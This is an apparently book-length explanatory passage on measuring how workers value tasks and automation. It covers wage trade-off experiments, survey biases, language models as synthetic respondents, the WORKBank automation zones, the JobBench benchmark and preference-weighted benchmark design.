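A time diary can record how people feel during a task, but not how much pay a better task is worth to them. Economists have long tried to estimate this from wages. In theory, an unpleasant job has to pay more than a pleasant one that needs the same skills, or nobody would take it. The extra pay is called a *compensating wage differential*. If a warehouse has to pay $2 an hour more to fill its night shift, $2 is what the last worker it hired needed to accept working nights. Other workers might have accepted for no extra pay, or refused at any wage.

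Comparisons of actual wages often imply the opposite of what workers prefer. In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, Mas and Pallais (2017) found that Americans who could vary when they started and finished work earned about 6 percent more than similar workers who couldn't. Those with a formal arrangement to work from home earned 10 percent more, and those whose irregular schedules changed from week to week earned 8 percent less. If these wage gaps reflected preferences, they would mean that workers accept lower pay in exchange for unpredictable hours.

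More likely, workers with more bargaining power or skill get both better pay and better conditions, and the survey data can't fully account for skill. Workers also don't see every vacancy, so some are stuck in jobs with worse pay and worse conditions. Estimating what a task is worth to workers from wages would have the same problem. Senior staff often have higher pay and fewer chores, but that doesn't mean workers find chores attractive.

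### Asking people to choose between jobs

Mas and Pallais avoided this problem by controlling the offers themselves. While hiring telephone interviewers in 68 American metropolitan areas in 2016, they added a *choice experiment* to the application form. About 7,000 applicants each chose between two versions of the job. In the main comparisons, one version was a standard 40-hour week in the office, and the other differed in one respect, such as allowing work from home. The researchers varied the wages at random, with gaps of up to $5 an hour, and promised not to look at the choices when deciding whom to hire.

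Some applicants weren't reading carefully, and an estimated 14.5 percent chose the less attractive job even when it paid $5 less. If inattentive applicants pick at random, another 14.5 percent picked the better job by chance, so about 29 percent weren't paying attention. If 80 percent of all applicants choose a job, the corrected share among those paying attention is (0.80 − 0.145) / (1 − 0.29), or about 92 percent. Inattention barely affects the average price but makes preferences look more spread out than they are.

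Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2019; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2023) covered more conditions in *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, using a survey meant to represent American workers. Each of 1,815 workers chose between two hypothetical jobs ten times. Most pairs started from the worker's own job, and the researchers changed two conditions at random and raised or lowered the wage by up to 25 percent. They told respondents to assume the two jobs were otherwise identical.

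The table gives the average *willingness to pay* for each condition as a share of the wage.

| What the worker gains | Mas and Pallais | Maestas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting their own schedule | 3% | 9.0% |
| Option to work from home | 8% | 4.1% |
| Avoiding hours that the employer sets a week ahead | 20% | not tested |
| Ten days of paid leave instead of none | not tested | 16.4% |
| Moderate instead of heavy physical activity | not tested | 14.9% |
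| Training in skills they could use elsewhere | not tested | 5.1% |
| Relaxed instead of fast pace | not tested | 4.4% |
| Frequent chances to benefit the community | not tested | 3.9% |
| Independence in how they work | not tested | 3.8% |

Workers valued moving from the worst combination of conditions to the best at 56 percent of the wage. They valued moderate physical activity more than mostly sitting (12.0 percent), so a machine that turns a manual job into a seated one may reduce physical activity more than they want.

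People making hypothetical choices have nothing at stake and may not mean their answers. Mas and Pallais gave a nationally representative panel hypothetical choices similar to those real job applicants had faced, and the two groups' valuations were close. Maestas and colleagues went back to their respondents three years later. Among people who had started in a job with a relaxed pace, those who still had one had originally valued it at 8.4 percent of their wage, compared with 1.1 percent for those who no longer did. The original valuations were much poorer predictors of who would move into better conditions, perhaps because that also depends on employers.

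### Putting a price on one task

A hospital could use the same method to find out what charting (routine record-keeping) is worth to its nurses. It would show each nurse pairs of jobs that differ only in the wage and in whether software does the charting, and ask which they would take. An analyst would then fit a *logit model*, which gives each job a score and assumes that people are more likely to choose a job the further its score is above the other's. Suppose the fitted scores are:

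score = 0.10 × hourly wage in dollars + 0.15 if software does the charting

The first number is the wage coefficient and the second is the task coefficient. Dividing the task coefficient by the wage coefficient turns it into money:

willingness to pay = 0.15 / 0.10 = $1.50 an hour

To check this, suppose the job with the software pays $40 an hour and the other pays $41.50. The software adds 0.15 to the first job's score and the extra $1.50 adds 0.15 to the second's, so nurses should split evenly. If both jobs pay $40, the first job's score is 0.15 higher, and the share of nurses who choose it is 1 / (1 + e^−0.15), or 54 percent.

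Nurses would give up the $1.50 in every paid hour, including hours when they aren't charting, which comes to $12 over an eight-hour shift. If charting takes two hours of the shift, they would be paying $6 for each hour of charting they avoid.

The coefficient can also be negative. If it were −0.30 for software that interprets test results, nurses would need $3.00 an hour more to accept the software. Allowing negative values is an advantage over the Stanford scale, which can't measure opposition.

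An estimate like this needs a margin of error. Suppose the standard errors are 0.05 for the task coefficient and 0.01 for the wage coefficient. The standard error of the ratio is about $0.52, and the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly $0.50 to $2.50. The hospital could be fairly confident that its nurses would give up some pay to avoid charting, but not that they would give up as much as a dollar.

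Comparing the price with others from the same occupation also helps. *Balancing the rota*, a choice experiment with registered nurses, found that they would need about 29 percent more pay to work only nights instead of only days, and about 5 percent more to work 12.5-hour shifts instead of 8-hour ones. At a wage of $40, our imaginary $1.50 is just under 4 percent. Nurses who valued charting software that little might much prefer a better rota.

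The job descriptions need care because people infer things that an offer doesn't state. *Job Ads as Signals* (2026) tested this with German workers by including a monthly public transport pass, whose price anyone can look up, among the features of a job. Many workers valued the pass at more than twice its price. In a second experiment, both the wage and an advertised benefit changed what people believed about parts of the job that the advert didn't mention. Nurses might take charting software as a sign of a modern, well-funded hospital, or of coming staff cuts. Telling them to assume that all else is equal may not be enough, so each offer should state the staffing level, the hours and what will happen to the time saved.

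The hospital should also let nurses reject both jobs, because a nurse may dislike both. *US workers' willingness to accept meatpacking jobs amid the COVID-19 pandemic* similarly measured the pay that would make people indifferent between a meatpacking job and their current situation.

### Experiments on AI at work since 2025

Researchers have begun to include AI in these experiments, though mostly as a feature of a whole job. In *Generative AI and Career Choices*, Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026) surveyed more than 7,000 Swiss adolescents aged around 15, when many choose an apprenticeship. Each chose three times between two occupations that differed in salary, opportunities for further training, the share of daily tasks done with generative AI, and the risk that technology would replace the whole occupation within five years.

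Listing AI use and the risk of replacement separately was sensible, because otherwise adolescents who avoided the AI-heavy occupation might only have been avoiding unemployment. On the whole, they disliked working with AI, girls more than boys. But they welcomed more of it as long as the total stayed moderate and the risk of replacement didn't rise, and further training made them more favourable. A single price for "AI at work" would therefore be misleading, since the tenth task that software takes over may be much less welcome than the first. They had little or no experience of the work, so the results are better evidence about recruitment than about what people already in the job want.

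WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market* reports a December 2025 survey of nearly 2,000 Americans in which workers' use of AI depended partly on how they thought it would affect their current productivity, but more on whether they saw it as a way to learn skills for their career. Someone might let software do a task they enjoy because knowing the software will help them get their next job. If they would give up only a little pay to keep the task, that would not mean they were tired of it.

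In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova (2026) asked 2,172 Dutch adults to evaluate workplaces that were identical except for who monitored safety: human supervisors, an AI system, or both. People expected less satisfaction and less meaningful work under either AI option, and adding human supervisors to the AI didn't help. They also thought the AI systems respected workers' privacy and dignity less. Yet when asked what wage would be fair, they did not consistently name a higher one to compensate.

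These experiments measure how workers value AI in general or in one supervisory role. None varied which of a worker's own tasks the machine would do, so an employer who wants to know how much workers value automating particular tasks will have to run that experiment.

### What a price leaves out

Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. Maestas and colleagues found that the full set of good working conditions was worth 47.9 percent of the wage to the lowest-paid fifth of workers and 61.4 percent to the highest-paid fifth. The lowest-paid fifth earned $12.50 an hour or less, so the package was worth at most about $6 an hour to them. The highest-paid fifth earned $38.18 or more, so it was worth at least $23 an hour to them. A hospital that ranked tasks by how much pay workers would give up to avoid them would automate what consultants dislike before what cleaners dislike, even if the cleaners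 disliked their tasks far more. Comparing people within the same pay grade avoids most of this bias.

An average wage trade-off, like an average rating, can hide the workers who care most. Mas and Pallais found that about 60 percent of applicants placed no value on setting their own schedule, while a quarter would give up at least 10 percent of their pay for it. An employer who saw only the average, 48 cents an hour, would conclude that few applicants cared about setting their own schedule.

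People also value working conditions more when they already have them. Workers who could set their own schedule valued this at 10.6 percent of their wage, about 4 percentage points more than those who couldn't. Some of them probably chose their job for the flexibility, and others may have grown used to it. If habit matters, workers will give up more pay to keep a task before a machine takes it than they would a year later, and it isn't obvious which amount to act on.

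Nikolova's respondents expected AI supervision to make a job worse but did not consistently put a figure on the loss. Some people may not think higher pay can make up for lost dignity. A hospital that relied on wage trade-offs alone could record their objection as zero.

Time diaries and wage trade-offs can also differ on how much the same condition matters. Constant time pressure reduced the women's enjoyment of work by about half the difference in enjoyment between commuting and relaxing with friends, but American workers would give up only 4.4 percent of their wage for a relaxed pace. The two studies sampled different people, and a "fast-paced" job may sound livelier than constant pressure feels. But people choosing between job descriptions may also underestimate how much the pace will wear on them, in which case their wage choices would understate the harm from a machine that speeds up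 their work.

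## Why the answers can mislead and how to correct them

A worker may give a task a low score for automation because they love the task, fear for their job, distrust the software, or suspect that a manager will see the answer. A survey designer can often find out which reason applies by varying the wording, the timing or the people who run the survey, and checking whether the answers change.

### Separating the task from the wage

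In WORKBank, workers wanted automation less for tasks they enjoyed more (a correlation of −0.28) and for tasks that made them worry more about losing their jobs to AI (−0.22). These are weak Spearman correlations, which compare rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. Enjoyment accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in how tasks rank on desire for automation, and job worry for about 5 percent.

The significance levels that Shao and colleagues report are consistent with correlations across 844 task averages, not 7,016 individual ratings. Noise in those averages weakens the correlations, so the true links are probably stronger. But the same people gave all three ratings, and someone who dislikes AI in general may have answered all of them accordingly, which could make the links look stronger than they are.

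Unlike the correlations, a randomised question can show what workers would want if the worry went away. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) surveyed 5,147 people in the United States and Germany in 2019. A random group was told about research in which robots had not reduced total employment, and this lowered their concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations. The effect came mostly from people who were pessimistic about technology, but worries about respondents' own jobs shifted more among the less pessimistic. General reassurance about the economy may therefore do little for the people most afraid for their own jobs, and a promise about the respondent's own job is a more direct test.

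Suppose a hospital surveys 400 nurses. A random half read this sentence before the Stanford desire question: "Assume the hospital guarantees in writing that your job, hours and pay will stay the same for three years." The other half read a neutral sentence of similar length. The numbers below are invented.

| Task | No guarantee | Guarantee | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
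| Recording vital signs | 3.4 | 4.1 | +0.7 | 0.46 to 0.94 |
| Interpreting test results | 1.9 | 2.1 | +0.2 | −0.04 to 0.44 |

With a standard deviation of 1.2 and 200 nurses in each half, the standard error of each difference is 1.2 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.12. Fear of losing their jobs lowered the nurses' wish to hand over record-keeping by about 0.7 points. The guarantee made little difference for test results, so the nurses probably want to keep that task for the thinking it involves or the status it gives them. The scale can't record opposition, so it may also have hidden a change in their answers about test results.

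The score of 4.1 applies only to nurses who have the guarantee. A hospital that quotes that score while planning to cut jobs has no evidence that its nurses consent. Nurses may also doubt the guarantee, so the survey should ask how likely they think the hospital would be to keep it. If few believe it, the true effect of job fears is larger than 0.7.

A ward with 40 nurses is too small for this design. With 20 in each half, the standard error rises to 0.38, and the survey would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more. Asking every nurse both versions would be more precise, but the nurses would then see what the survey was testing.

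### Answers that go out of date

Workers answered the Stanford survey in early 2025, when many knew AI mainly as a chatbot. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* describes agents that now book travel, pay online and negotiate purchases. More people also have direct experience with AI. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* that 28 percent of US employees use it at least weekly. The answers about how much human help a task needs are probably the most outdated, along with the experts' ratings of what AI could do and the fears about accuracy that workers voiced in interviews.

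People also revise their opinions of AI slowly. In the experiments in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who thought the AI was more accurate delegated more decisions to it, but in one condition they changed that belief only about half as much as the evidence warranted. A worker who tried a poor tool in 2025 may still judge AI by that experience.

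Showing workers current AI output before asking what they want automated should help. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), people with relevant job experience graded the work of 41 language models on 12,078 examples of O\*NET tasks. An employer could have each worker grade a few current outputs for their own tasks before asking what they would hand over.

Using a system also changes people's opinions. In *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026) surveyed 124 employees of North Carolina's transport department before and after an eight-week trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. They sorted people into three groups by how useful, easy and trustworthy they found the tool and whether they meant to use it. After the trial, 68 percent of the most enthusiastic group had moved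 to a less enthusiastic one, and 40 percent of the sceptics had become more positive. Concerns about accuracy and privacy fell, while concerns about jobs and skills rose.

Some of this movement is a statistical artefact, because people who land in an extreme group partly by chance tend to give more ordinary answers the second time. The study had no comparison group without the tool, so the size of this effect is unknown. But the average rating of the tool's usefulness also fell, which suggests real disappointment.

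No study has tested how often to repeat a task survey. A reasonable schedule would be to ask before the system arrives, after about eight weeks of use, and then once a year. It makes sense to ask sooner if a new version changes what the system can do or who answers for its errors.

### Predicting how a changed job will feel

When people say whether they want a task automated, they are predicting how they would feel without it, so their answers can mislead if those predictions are wrong. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people who expected automation to make an activity less fulfilling wanted less of it automated.

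Kaplan, Winslow and colleagues (2020), in *“Worse than I anticipated” or “This isn’t so bad”?*, tested such predictions on real work. They asked 214 American workers to list tasks they expected to do the following week and predict how happy, relaxed, angry, anxious and tired each would make them. The workers then reported how they had felt during 767 tasks. Their predictions were not generally too optimistic or too pessimistic, but for each feeling, only about half came within half a standard deviation of what they later reported. A group's average prediction may therefore be accurate while many individual ones are wrong. How a job will feel after software changes it is probably harder to predict than how next week's tasks will feel.

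People consistently overestimate how much time a chatbot will save them on short tasks. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, had people do tasks such as simple arithmetic and answering factual questions, with or without a chatbot. Other people, asked to predict how long the tasks would take, expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds on average, but it saved 7.5. On the easier versions, it made people 10 seconds slower because they had to write a prompt and read the reply. A chatbot may save meaningful time on longer tasks, but a worker who wants to hand over a two-minute chore to free up time may be disappointed.

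Brief experience did not correct the error, and people were more inclined to think the chatbot was faster after doing two tasks with it. The transport employees became less impressed over eight weeks, perhaps because they were using the tool for their own work. A trial should therefore last several weeks, record how long the task takes with and without the system, and let workers return to their old way of working.

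### Workers who have learned to ask for little

A worker can answer honestly and predict correctly but still want less than they would if they had known better conditions. Philosophers call such wishes *adaptive preferences*. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster compared them to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster objected to these preferences because they form through a process that people neither notice nor control, unlike a deliberate decision to want something else.

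The economist Amartya Sen used the idea to argue that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people live. He cited a 1944 health survey near Calcutta in which 48.5 percent of widowers but only 2.5 percent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although widows were generally more deprived. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Men there earned more and could move up to better work, and she had come to accept this. If asked whether she wanted a machine to carry the bricks, a worker in her position might say no because nobody had ever offered her anything better.

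Nussbaum's remedy is a list of things every society owes its members, such as bodily health and some control over their surroundings, whether or not they ask for them. Critics object that this lets outsiders overrule the people they want to help. Many people who accept bad terms know how bad the terms are. The Mumbai ragpickers who valued their income did not think garbage was pleasant, but they had few alternatives.

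The objection is strong enough that an employer should not simply discount an answer that looks adaptive. It can improve the options and ask again. For example, a warehouse could lend its packers lifting equipment for a month on the same pay, or ask packers at a better-run site what they would refuse to go back to. If workers give the same answer when they have a real alternative, the employer has much less reason to doubt it. Lethal hazards are different, since safety law applies whether or not workers complain, but workers should still help choose between a machine, better equipment and more staff.

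Workers who ask for a machine may have got used to an excessive workload, just as workers who refuse one may have got used to the old way of working. An employer may be tempted to consider the effect of habit only when workers refuse.

### Who asks, and who answers

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have withheld honest answers because they feared for their jobs or thought someone was watching. The risk is greater when the employer runs the survey, and the bias could go either way. Staff may feign enthusiasm for a system that management has already bought, or play down their interest to avoid looking lazy.

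The second fear has some basis. In the *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) experiment, workers relied less on AI recommendations when evaluators could see how often they used them, even though their performance suffered. When the same workers later evaluated others, they penalised three extra uses of an AI recommendation slightly more than one wrong answer.

An employer can reduce workers' fear of answering honestly by having a union, works council or university run the survey and publish results only for groups large enough to hide individuals. It can measure the remaining fear with a *list experiment*. Half the nurses see four harmless statements, such as "I would like to start later", and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "I would stop the charting software if I could". If the first half agree with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3,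 about 40 percent agree with the extra statement, and no individual has revealed their view. If only 20 percent say so when asked directly, about half of the opponents are hiding their view out of fear. The method needs many people, because even with 200 in each half and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 20 to 60 percent.

Online panels reduce workers' fear of their boss but attract people who are comfortable with computers. AI use at work is very uneven. In *AI at Work* (2026), a survey by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the polling firm Ipsos, 54 percent of white-collar workers used AI at least monthly, compared with 21 percent of blue-collar workers. Shao and colleagues checked that their sample resembled the US workforce by sector, but a sample can match on sector and still contain too many AI users.

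Weighting can partly correct this. Suppose 70 percent of a panel uses AI weekly and rates a task 3.3 on average, while the rest rate it 2.7. The raw mean is 0.70 × 3.3 + 0.30 × 2.7 = 3.12, which counts as wanted on the Stanford cut-off. Weighting weekly users to 28 percent, the figure Chalfant reports, would lower the mean to 0.28 × 3.3 + 0.72 × 2.7 = 2.87, and the task would no longer count. Weighting works only for characteristics the survey recorded, and it can't add people the panel never reached.

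### Language models as stand-ins for workers

Because surveys are slow and expensive, some researchers ask a language model to answer as if it were a particular person. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) summarises the encouraging results, including an early study in which GPT-3 answered as if it had the backgrounds of real respondents to an American election survey. Correlations between simulated and real answers ranged from 0.90 to 0.94.

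In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic details of real people and had the models answer questions from an American survey and one covering 63 countries. They compared the models with simple statistical predictors, such as a table that returns the most common answer among people with the same demographics. No model predicted individuals' answers better than the best of these predictors, and on the international survey the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

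The models reproduced the overall spread of answers reasonably well but greatly exaggerated the differences between groups. Political leaning explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Chen and colleagues gave the models only demographic descriptions, so a model given a long interview with each person might do better.

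These faults are serious for a task survey. A model answering as a nurse is likely to give a typical nurse's answers, but an employer most needs to know how much its nurses disagree. The task explained little of the variation in WORKBank's desire ratings, so a model that knows the task but little about the person has little basis for predicting that person's rating.

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* shows that a validity check can easily overstate a model's accuracy. When the researchers added GPT-4o's ratings to those of human workers, a measure of agreement rose from 0.634 to 0.742, a gain of 0.108. Agreement still rose by 0.079 when they shuffled GPT-4o's ratings so that they no longer matched the tasks, so only about a quarter of the gain came from its judgments of particular tasks. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's ratings differed from a worker's by 1.10 points on average, while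 two workers differed by about 1.02. These results are fair for one additional rater, but they only weakly support using GPT-4o to rate thousands of tasks that no worker had rated.

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that a model's general ability does not show that its simulated answers are valid, and that researchers must validate them for each use. For a task survey, they could hide some of the human ratings, have the model predict them, and check whether its predictions are more accurate than the occupation's average rating. Until they are, models are better used to find confusing questions before real workers see them.

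### Why usage logs are poor evidence of desire

Economists often trust *revealed* preferences, which they infer from people's choices, more than *stated* preferences, which people report. Choices reveal preferences well when people know their options and choose freely among them, but workers seldom choose their software that way.

Shao and colleagues compared desire with records from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, for December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations keenest on automation accounted for 1.26 percent of usage. Shao and colleagues conclude that usage lags behind what workers need. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many people work in those occupations, because if they employ about 1 percent of workers, they use the chatbot as much as anyone else. Some of the occupational averages also come from only ten respondents. The comparison is still a good reason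 not to read demand from logs. They miss tasks that the tools can't yet do, and they can differ from desire for other reasons too:

- **Access.** In Groundwork Collaborative's survey, half of the workers who earned under $50,000 and had no college degree never used AI at work.
- **Orders.** One firm opened an AI assistant to staff in March 2025, and only 14.8 percent had tried it by the end of the month. According to *When Less Is More* (2026), first use jumped once the firm required 200 queries from each employee. The logs from April would have looked like enthusiasm.
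- **Visibility.** Workers who think evaluators will mark them down for using AI use it less than they would like.
- **Habit.** In Yu and colleagues' experiment, people who had just done two tasks with a chatbot chose it for 44.5 percent of the next ones, against 27.7 percent of those who had worked alone.

Stated preferences can also fail to predict behaviour. Yu and colleagues asked one group whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI, and let another group choose while doing the tasks. The first group chose AI for 33 percent of tasks and the second used it for 47 percent. For five tasks, including naming the colour you get by mixing black and white, hardly anyone in the first group wanted AI, but between 21 and 54 percent of the second group used it.

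The people who used AI saved no significant time and reported slightly more mental effort than those who didn't. They may have used it simply because it was available, so an employer would be unwise to treat their behaviour as a considered wish to give up the task.

Logs become better evidence when workers can switch the system on or off for each task, have had training, face no quota, and know that managers can't see individual records. If the logs still disagree with the survey after a few months, it is worth interviewing the people who said they wanted the system but turned it off.

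### Checks for judging a survey

1. **Who answered?** Check that they do the task themselves, and compare how often they use AI with the figure for the whole workforce.
2. **Who could see the answers?** If managers could, look for an anonymous survey to compare.
3. **What did people assume about their jobs and pay?** If the question didn't tell them, they guessed.
4. **How many people rated each task, and how much did they disagree?** Distrust any ranking of single tasks based on fewer than about ten people.
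5. **When did they answer, and had they used a current system?** Opinions about accuracy go stale first.
6. **What alternatives did they have?** People choosing between a bad job and a machine may have wanted better equipment or more staff.
7. **Did a language model supply any of the answers?** If so, look for a test against hidden human ratings and a simple baseline.
8. **Does the evidence of demand come from usage?** Find out who had access, and whether anyone had orders to use the system.

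## Choosing what to build

Developers can learn from a sound survey which tasks workers want to hand over, but not whether a machine could do them. Shao and colleagues therefore also collected ratings of what AI could do, which makes WORKBank the natural place to start.

### Four zones

Shao and colleagues asked 52 AI experts to rate how far current systems could do each of the 844 tasks, using the same five-point scale as the workers. Of the experts, 25 were PhD students, 12 were postdocs or professors, and 15 worked in industry. At least two rated each task, with further reviews to keep the standard deviation of a task's ratings to 1 point or less. Combining the two averages gives four zones:

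| Zone | Workers' desire | AI capability | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation "Green Light" | High | High | 43.1% |
| Automation "Red Light" | Low | High | 31.6% |
| R&D Opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% |
| Low Priority | Low | Low | 12.6% |

The cut-off for high desire must be 3 or slightly lower, because 55.8 percent of tasks were in the two high-desire zones but only 46.1 percent averaged above 3.

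The next table shows where three tasks fall when an average of 3 or more counts as high on both measures. The workers' scores come from WORKBank, but the expert ratings are invented.

| Task | Workers' desire | Two experts' ratings | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers scheduling appointments | 5.00 | 4 and 5 | Green Light |
| Graphic designers creating designs and sample layouts | 1.78 | 4 and 4 | Red Light |
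| Computer research scientists preparing and monitoring budgets | 4.17 | 2 and 3 | R&D Opportunity |

A developer could build the scheduling tool now and expect workers to welcome it. The layout tool would work too, but many designers would resent it. The budget tool needs research first, although it would have been in the Green Light zone if one expert had answered 3 instead of 2.

Such small differences matter because the experts agreed only moderately on capability. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.539, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers often treat about 0.67 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The experts also knew AI better than they knew the jobs, and a one-line task description leaves out a lot of what makes a task hard.

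The desire scores are noisy too, as the earlier calculation from WORKBank's variances showed. Shao and colleagues found similar zone shares when they looked only at the 238 tasks with the clearest worker ratings. This suggests the overall proportions are stable, but it doesn't show that any particular task is in the right zone. A developer should treat a zone as a reason to talk to the people who do the task.

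### Capability says little about desire

Workers' desire for automation correlated weakly (0.17) with experts' ratings of AI capability. Of the tasks that experts thought AI could do well, 58 percent were in a high-desire zone, compared with 50 percent of the tasks they thought it did badly. A developer who picks tasks because AI is good at them will therefore match workers' wishes only slightly better than one who ignores capability.

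The true correlation between capability and desire is probably stronger, because noise in both ratings weakens the measured one. If about 30 percent of the variation in the average desire ratings is real, and about 70 percent of the variation in the experts' average ratings is, the usual correction gives 0.17 / √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.37. Even then, capability would account for only about 14 percent of the variation in desire.

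### Do startups build what workers don't want?

Shao and colleagues also checked where startups were putting their effort, using companies funded by Y Combinator, an American startup accelerator. They collected 5,156 company descriptions in April 2025. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, classified 1,723 of the companies as AI-related. For each of these companies and each task, the model then judged whether the people who do the task were among the company's main intended users. One company could match many tasks.

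The researchers found that 41.0 percent of the matches fell in the Red Light and Low Priority zones, where workers' desire for automation is low, and they describe this as a critical mismatch between investment and workers' wishes. But those zones contain 44.2 percent of the tasks, so startups picking tasks at random would have landed there slightly more often. Per task, the low-desire zones received 0.93 times the average number of matches (41.0 / 44.2), and the high-desire zones received 1.06 times the average (59.0 / 55.8). Even this small difference may be due to chance, because the researchers found no significant difference between zones in the number of companies per task.

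The data suggest that startups pay little attention to what workers want automated, but they don't show that startups prefer to automate tasks workers don't want automated.

The matching method may also have missed the products that workers would most dislike. If a startup sells employers an AI system that makes sales calls, its users are managers, so the model could reasonably classify telemarketers as non-users. The count also gives small and large startups equal weight, so it doesn't reflect how much money is behind them.

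The researchers applied a similar method to 1,222 research papers on AI agents and found more of them in the R&D Opportunity zone, which they considered encouraging. However, the model matched 1,169 of the papers (96 percent) to a single task, computer research scientists applying their expertise to create new technology. That describes nearly any paper in the field, so the result gives little information about which workers the research might help.

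### How rising capability moves tasks

The experts judged the AI of early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* counts a model as successful if an experienced worker thinks a manager would accept its output without edits. On text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by a similar amount on short and long tasks.

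JobBench, the benchmark built from WORKBank's ratings, tests AI models on work from fields where people want to delegate. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 as the Stanford survey closed, scored 21.9 percent. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, scored 45.9 percent with the same agent software.

Neither study rated WORKBank's tasks again, so any claim about which tasks have changed zones is an inference. Better AI moves a task from R&D Opportunity to Green Light if workers want it automated, and from Low Priority to Red Light if they don't. If AI became good at all 844 tasks and workers' wishes stayed the same, 55.8 percent would be in Green Light and 44.2 percent in Red Light. The capability rating would no longer help a developer choose between tasks, and the desire rating would matter more.

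Developers should therefore be wary of ignoring tasks labeled Low Priority. Some are now easy to automate, and workers may not want them automated any more than before. Keeping the map up to date requires new capability ratings at least every year, and preferably tests of current systems on the task itself.

### A benchmark made of work people want to hand over

AI companies use benchmarks to decide what to improve, so the tasks in a benchmark influence what gets built. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, tests models on economically valuable work. Li and colleagues designed JobBench, released in May 2026, around work that people want to delegate. They built it in four steps:

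1. **Choose occupations.** They took occupations with an average desire score above 3 in WORKBank, ranked them by the total wages paid in each, and ended up with 35.
2. **Choose duties.** Within those occupations, they kept duties that also scored above 3, could be done digitally and could be graded.
3. **Write the tasks.** People with relevant experience sketched realistic assignments, which the team expanded with AI help into folders of source files, instructions and grading criteria.
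4. **Filter them.** An AI agent audited each task, human annotators reviewed it, and several agents attempted it. About 71 percent of the tasks survived.

JobBench has 130 tasks, half of them in an easier set. Reporters in the survey wanted to hand over checking facts against reference material. In the corresponding JobBench task, the agent receives water-quality data, official guidance and health records from different years, and must work out where pollution exceeded the limits and which communities are at risk. GDPval's reporter task, by contrast, is to edit a story from sources someone has already assembled.

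Each JobBench task has several grading items, each made up of yes-or-no criteria, and an agent earns an item's points only if it meets every criterion in it. For example, if a task has items worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and an agent misses one of the four criteria in the 3-point item but meets all the others, it scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 70 percent. This rule penalizes an agent that reaches the right number by the wrong reasoning.

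In the May results, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on the harder set with 45.9 percent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 42.7 percent. No model from outside the Claude and GPT families reached 19 percent. Scores also depended on the agent program running the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.9 percent with one program and 30.6 percent with another. Newer models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

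Li and colleagues contrast GPT-5.4's 38.9 percent on JobBench with its 83.0 percent on GDPval, but the two scores measure different things. The GDPval score is how often graders judged the model's work at least as good as a human expert's, while the JobBench score is the share of points the model earned. JobBench's leaderboard has no score for human professionals, who might also miss some criteria, so 38.9 percent could be closer to or further from human performance than it looks.

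JobBench is an improvement for a developer who wants to serve workers, but it follows their wishes only loosely. Li and colleagues still ranked occupations by wages, so a small occupation with a hated chore was less likely to be included. They also kept a task only if the trial agents, taken together, had passed more than 90 percent of its grading items. That removes faulty tasks, but also work that no current agent can do, which a research team might most want to target. Some duties probably scored above 3 by chance, since so few people rated each one.

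Choosing tasks that workers want automated also does not protect anyone's job, and Li and colleagues warn against using the scores to decide whether AI can replace workers.

### Weighting a benchmark by workers' preferences

Most benchmarks give every item equal weight. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (May 2026) argues that equal weights push AI labs towards whatever is easiest to improve, and derives weights that account for how much people value each item.

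In the single-item case, a lab spends effort *a*, which raises the item's score by *Aa* and costs the lab *½ca²*. If the benchmark gives the item weight *v*, the lab gains *vAa*, and its best choice of effort is *a = Av/c*. The item then improves by *xv*, where *x = A²/c* measures how easy the item is to improve.

The benchmark's designer wants improvements that people value, less the cost of the lab's effort and of the risk it takes. Let *w* be the value of improving the item, *s* the random variation in results and *r* the lab's dislike of risk. The designer then chooses *v* to maximise:

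wxv − ½xv² − ½rsv²

Setting the derivative with respect to *v* to zero gives the best weight:

v* = xw / (x + rs)

Suppose two items are each worth 4 to workers and have an *x* of 2, with *r* at 1. If the first has a noise level of 0.5 and the second has a noise level of 6, their weights are 8 / 2.5 = 3.2 and 8 / 8 = 1. The second gets less weight because a lab would hesitate to invest in something with such unpredictable results. A third item is very easy to improve, with an *x* of 10 and noise of 0.5, but is worth only 1 to workers. Its weight is 10 / 10.5, or about 0.95. The weight can never exceed the item's value, so ease of improvement cannot make an unwanted item count for a lot.

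For a whole benchmark, the formula becomes:

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹ M w

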